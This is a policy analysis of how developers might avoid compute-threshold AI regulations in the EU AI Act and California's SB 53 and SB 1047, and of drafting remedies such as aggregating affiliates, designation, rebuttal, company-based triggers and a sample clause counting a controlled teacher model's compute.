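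That objection is strong for failed experiments, which usually add little to the finished model. It is weaker for teacher models, where a single entry can be more than ten times the student's own training compute. Itemised reports would be useful even if the law kept exempting the teacher, because a regulator would learn that the teacher exists. Neither the EU nor California requires itemised reports.

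Measurement rules can also give developers leeway near a threshold. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, compared with the EU's margin of 30%. It also lets developers estimate compute by multiplying the time their chips ran by the chips' top speed. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, a run of 9 × 10^24 operations would be counted as 2.25 × 10^25, so a developer near the threshold will prefer the formula based on parameters and tokens. A law could require both figures, because a cloud company's invoices can confirm the chip time.

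### Adding up companies and models

The simplest fix to California's SB 53 would be to copy the words "together with its affiliates" from the revenue test into the compute test. The law would then cover the two subsidiaries in the earlier example, which together used 1.05 × 10^26 operations on one model. A parent company can easily find out what its subsidiaries have trained, and the change would not affect independent start-ups.

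Ball and Ramakrishnan point to other areas of American law that deal with companies splitting themselves up. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold owners liable for a company they have abused. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labor law treats nominally separate firms as one employer if they operate as an integrated business, and banking law has tests for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such methods to work better on AI than elsewhere, because so few companies are at the frontier that a contrived restructuring would be obvious. I find this convincing for well-known American developers, but less so for a group with foreign affiliates or a web of minority investments.

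SB 53 doesn't define control, and defining it by a percentage of ownership would help. American banking law treats an owner of 25% of a bank's voting shares as controlling it. An owner could avoid a fixed threshold by holding 24.9%, so the same law lets the Federal Reserve find a "controlling influence" below 25%.

Adding together the compute of affiliated firms doesn't cover unrelated firms that each train the same model a little further. The EU's one-third rule could cover them if it measured all later training together against the original run, instead of letting each firm measure only its own share. Each firm would then need to know how much compute earlier firms had used. If anyone who published weights also had to publish a running total of compute, later firms could find that figure with almost no effort, at least where every earlier firm had complied.

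### Cost as a second trigger

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that a later amendment added the cost condition because critics had objected that cheaper computing would bring in ever more models. But requiring both conditions lets developers avoid coverage by staying under either one, and falling prices can put them under the cost threshold without any effort. A run of 10^26 operations may already cost less than $100 million, so a model could exceed the compute threshold today and still fall outside the bill.

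Joining the compute and cost conditions with "or" makes the threshold harder to avoid. A developer that moved its spending from the training run to bought data, answers from another company's model or training environments could stay under the compute line and still exceed the cost line. This works only if the law counts that spending toward the cost line, and SB 1047 counted only the cost of compute.

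Developers can also adjust a model's training cost more easily than the number of operations used to train it. A developer may own its chips, or get a large discount from a cloud company that has invested in it. SB 1047 dealt with this by pricing all compute at the average market rate for cloud computing when training started. Like compute thresholds, a cost trigger still misses cheap models that perform well. New York dropped its cost condition in March 2026, and neither California nor the EU has one. However, training cost is among the criteria the EU may consider when it designates a model.

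### Designation below the line and rebuttal above it

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the AI Act as it stood in July 2026, contains two routes into the systemic-risk tier besides the compute presumption. A model qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to these. The word "impact" matters for distillation because a distilled model is usually less capable than the best models but may be so cheap that far more businesses depend on it.

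Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider, including parameters, data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Because market impact is only one criterion, a model with 12,000 such users is not automatically in the tier, and a developer can't guarantee staying out of it by stopping at 9,900.

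Reach is a reasonable guide to some risks. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, proposes a way to measure reach and gives bias as an example of a risk that matters when many people use a model. But reach is a poor guide to the danger that one criminal group will use a little-known model to attack a hospital.

The designation procedure favours the regulator. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can designate a model that nobody notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, so customers and competitors can see which models are missing from it.

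The Commission can designate a distilled student, a model that several firms trained in turn, or one trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. But a provider can't tell in advance whether the Commission will do so, and the decision may come after the model has been on sale for months. The Commission also has to notice and test the model with the small staff it has for this work.

Rebuttal corrects the opposite mistake. When a provider notifies the Commission that its model exceeds the 10^25 threshold, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A provider that used an inefficient training method, for example, might show that its model performs no better than much smaller ones. If the evidence is insufficient, the Commission rejects the claim and the duties still apply. Rebuttal lets lawmakers set a lower threshold without permanently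 regulating weak models, and it puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best. California's SB 53 has neither designation nor rebuttal.

An early draft of SB 1047 included capability in its threshold. The May 2024 version, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, also covered models that one could reasonably expect to have "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have caught many distilled models. It would also have caught models that reached that performance through genuine efficiency gains, and more of them every year, because the 2024 standard was fixed. The final bill left this test out.

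Ball and Ramakrishnan object more generally that triggers based on dangerous capabilities give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. A regulator that runs its own tests avoids part of this problem, but it still learns less if the developer, which knows best where to look, has an incentive to stay ignorant.

### Duties on companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most disputes about counting by regulating the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on developing advanced general-purpose AI. It would not cover a bank that spends heavily on software to detect fraud. In 2025 they estimated that the United States had five to ten frontier developers.

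A covered company's duties would extend to everything it does, including its distilled student models, updates and unreleased teacher models. They would also cover risks that rules about models don't, such as a rival state stealing an algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems. The company might have to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it trains, stores or deploys. Nobody would need to decide whether an update was a new model. Companies can game a fixed reporting date, as banks did by shrinking every December, but Ball and Ramakrishnan would also have companies disclose major decisions between reports.

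They discuss two objections. The first is that a company could divide its spending among several entities, which they answer by pointing to the doctrines on common control. The second, which worries them more, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far below any spending threshold. They admit they have no very good answer to this. They argue that if this happened, the largest developers would still need special rules, and society would also have to spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

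Their research-spending trigger also depends on how the law counts costs. Suppose a company buys $2 billion of chips that last five years. If the law counts the full purchase immediately, the company crosses the threshold this year. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' life, as an accountant would, only $400 million counts each year and the company stays under. Engineers who split their time between research and products raise similar questions. Ball also objected in 2024 that compute is a cost firms want to cut anyway, and the same is true of research spending.

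The better argument for a spending threshold is that it changes slowly and takes little technical knowledge to apply. A frontier company would find it much harder to cut its whole research budget below $1 billion than to make one small model.

They also describe a hybrid, in which training a single model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law. SB 53 does this only in part, since its safety framework has to cover only frontier models and can leave out smaller models distilled from them. Extending the framework to any model trained on a frontier model's outputs would close that gap without a new threshold.

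### Smaller steps

Splitting one large jump in duties into several smaller ones gives developers less reason to stay under a threshold. In the earlier example, Firm B saved €1 million in compliance costs by cutting its model to just under 10^25 operations, while restructuring and the risk of a fine cost it €0.35 million. If the EU spread the same duties over three equal steps, each at a higher level of compute, the saving at each step would be about €0.33 million. Firm B would lose money by staying under any one of them.

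The result depends on those fixed costs. If restructuring were free and carried no risk, firms planning up to about 26% more than a single threshold would gain from staying under it. With three steps, firms planning up to about 14% more than the first step would still gain from staying under it. Making the step one-third the size only cuts the range by about half, because the profit a firm loses grows roughly with the square of the amount it cuts from its plan.

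Some duties are easier to split into tiers than others. A law can require more days of testing or a more thorough audit as compute rises, but a company either publishes a safety framework or doesn't. Each additional threshold also creates another boundary that lawyers can dispute.

The EU and California both have two tiers of duty, though California's arose partly by accident, through amendments meant to meet opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists these amendments. One gave developers with less than $500 million in revenue a simpler transparency report. Another removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, so crossing that threshold still takes a developer from no duties under the bill to the first tier.

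### Who can move the line

The EU leaves updates to the Commission, which must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a binding measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a rebuttal mechanism. An internal note from early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*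 (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in July.

California's system is weaker on paper. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions yearly but can only advise the legislature, which must pass a new law to change them. Earlier drafts of the law would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its definition by regulation every year. There is no record yet of how the legislature responds to the Department's reviews.

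A federal agency with a similar power might have trouble defending its choices in court. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two changes in how American courts treat agencies. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to authorise major decisions clearly. A statute would therefore have to state clearly that the agency may change the threshold, and by what criteria.

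Frequent updates can help a rule catch products designed to avoid it. The 2023 and 2025 revisions to American export controls each covered chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the previous rule. But Nvidia responded to the first revision with a new design, and BIS changed its approach again in January 2026. Annual reviews may be too slow for AI, because a developer can distil a new model in weeks.

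Updating a threshold also carries risks. Pressure on the Commission has mainly been to raise the threshold, which would exempt models that the rules now cover. A change can also take effect while a company is halfway through a training run, or reward a company that rushes to start one before the new rule applies. When Congress changed the treatment of trust preferred securities, it prevented a similar rush by measuring banks' size on a date that had already passed.

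### An anti-avoidance rule from tax law

Tax authorities have long dealt with contrived arrangements. Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive (Directive 2016/1164) requires member states to ignore an arrangement when calculating tax if it is not genuine and one of its main purposes is to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. An arrangement is not genuine if it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

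The American economic-substance rule, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, also has two parts. Where it is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A transaction that fails either part gets no tax benefit. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts, and an honest belief that the scheme was lawful is no defence.

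A similar rule for AI would work well against arrangements whose only purpose is to avoid or delay regulation. Two partners might split a training run solely to keep each of them under the threshold. A company might have sold a half-finished model to a single customer in July 2025 solely to get two more years to comply under the EU's transition rule. A regulator could apply the law as if the split or the sale had not happened.

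It would work badly against distillation. A company nearly always has a commercial reason to make a smaller model, and often has one for keeping the teacher model to itself, so both tax tests would treat such a plan as genuine. They also wouldn't help much against a developer that stops training at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, because its model really is smaller, just as someone who chooses to earn less really does have less income to tax.

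The regulator would also have to prove purpose, probably from internal messages, and companies would soon learn to keep such evidence out of writing. A drafter could make the rule less harsh by leaving out the American penalty. If the regulator could only bring the model under the law from the date of its decision, a company that had misjudged a vague standard would have to comply from then on but would not be fined for failing to comply earlier. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains a general rule of this kind.

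### Precise rules and broad standards

A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to obey and enforce, because every driver and judge has to work out what is reasonable. Kaplow concluded that rules make sense for conduct that happens often and in much the same way, since the work of writing one is spread over many cases, and that standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

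Frontier models are few and differ from one another, so by Kaplow's reasoning a standard suits them better than it suits bank deposits or car weights. But developers also need to know before they start training whether the law will apply, and a numerical threshold lets them work that out.

The author of a rule can usually ignore an odd case that the rule treats wrongly, because it rarely comes up. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach argues that tax is different. Once advisers notice that the odd case saves money, their clients arrange their affairs to fit it, and it stops being rare. The legislature adds an exception, advisers find a gap in it, and the rules grow longer every year. Weisbach proposed adding a broad standard against abuse, which allows the rules themselves to stay simple.

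AI developers are in a similar position. When the EU chose its threshold, few models were distilled from one ten times larger, but distillation is now routine. Writing a separate counting rule for every technique, as Pistillo and Villalobos partly propose, would lead to the growth in rules that Weisbach described. The EU comes closer to his solution by combining a numerical threshold with a power to designate models below it. Most developers only need to check the threshold, while the few with very capable models below it can't be sure whether they will be designated. If the regulator never uses this power, however, developers will soon be able to plan as if it didn't exist.

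### A sample clause

A narrower clause could deal with the unreleased teacher without asking about anybody's motives:

> A model's training compute includes the training compute of any other model, released or not, whose outputs the developer used to train it, if that other model is controlled by the developer or by anyone under common control or acting in concert with the developer. The authority must exempt a model if its developer shows that it is substantially less capable than models trained with compute at the threshold.

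Under the clause, the teacher's 5 × 10^25 operations are added to the student's 4 × 10^24, so the student's total is at least 5.4 × 10^25. That is far above the EU line, whatever the company's reasons for keeping the teacher private. If the student is a small model for translating menus on a phone, the company can get an exemption by showing that the model is weak.

The company that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations found a better algorithm that needed only 9 × 10^25. It used no other model's outputs, so its total stays at 9 × 10^25, below the American threshold. A tax-style rule would depend on why the company wanted the better algorithm. This clause disregards motive, so it also exempts a company that adopted the algorithm purely to escape the law. That seems acceptable, because the remedy for better algorithms is to move the threshold.

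Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case where a covered model invents a new design and the developer uses that design to train a successor with much less compute. The clause counts the first model only if its outputs were also used to train the successor. Counting every model that contributed an idea would be impossible to administer.

The clause has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't cover students that learn from another company's model, because their developers usually can't find out how much compute the teacher took, so regulating these students would depend on designation. Second, the compute it counts accumulates across generations. Including the compute of a teacher's own teacher closes the gap that New York's clause left for a student of a student, but a large developer normally uses each generation of models to help train the next, so after a few years nearly every model it made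 would exceed the threshold. The clause would then work much like company-based regulation, with the exemption as the only way out, and the authority would need a quick procedure for clearing small models in groups.

### Where the evidence is

In the table, "evidence" means somebody observed how firms behaved under a comparable rule in another field. "Argument" means the choice should work because of its design, but no such observation supports it. A dash means little or no effect. The Irish forests and the Madrid ring road are evidence that people split projects, but nobody measured how much splitting stopped once authorities began to add the pieces together. The entry for smaller steps is also uncertain, because American banks got relief from many duties at the same time as the steps changed.

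| Drafting choice | Distillation | Divided training or companies | Partial openness | Release timing and labels | Stopping just short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, itemised count | Argument | Argument | – | – | – |
| Sample clause on controlled teachers | Argument | – | – | – | – |
| Adding up affiliates and partners | Argument | Argument | – | – | – |
| Cost or compute, whichever is exceeded | Argument | – | – | – | – |
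| Designation below the line | Argument | Argument | Argument | – | Argument |
| Company-based trigger | Argument | Argument | Argument | Argument | Evidence against: banks held their size under $10 billion |
| Duties that continue between releases | – | – | – | Evidence: no clear gap in pollution near daily air monitors | – |
| Smaller steps | – | – | – | – | Evidence: less bunching among large banks after 2019 |
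| Regular updating | Argument | – | – | – | Evidence: new chip rules caught each redesigned chip, until the next one |
| General anti-avoidance rule | – | Argument | – | Argument | – |
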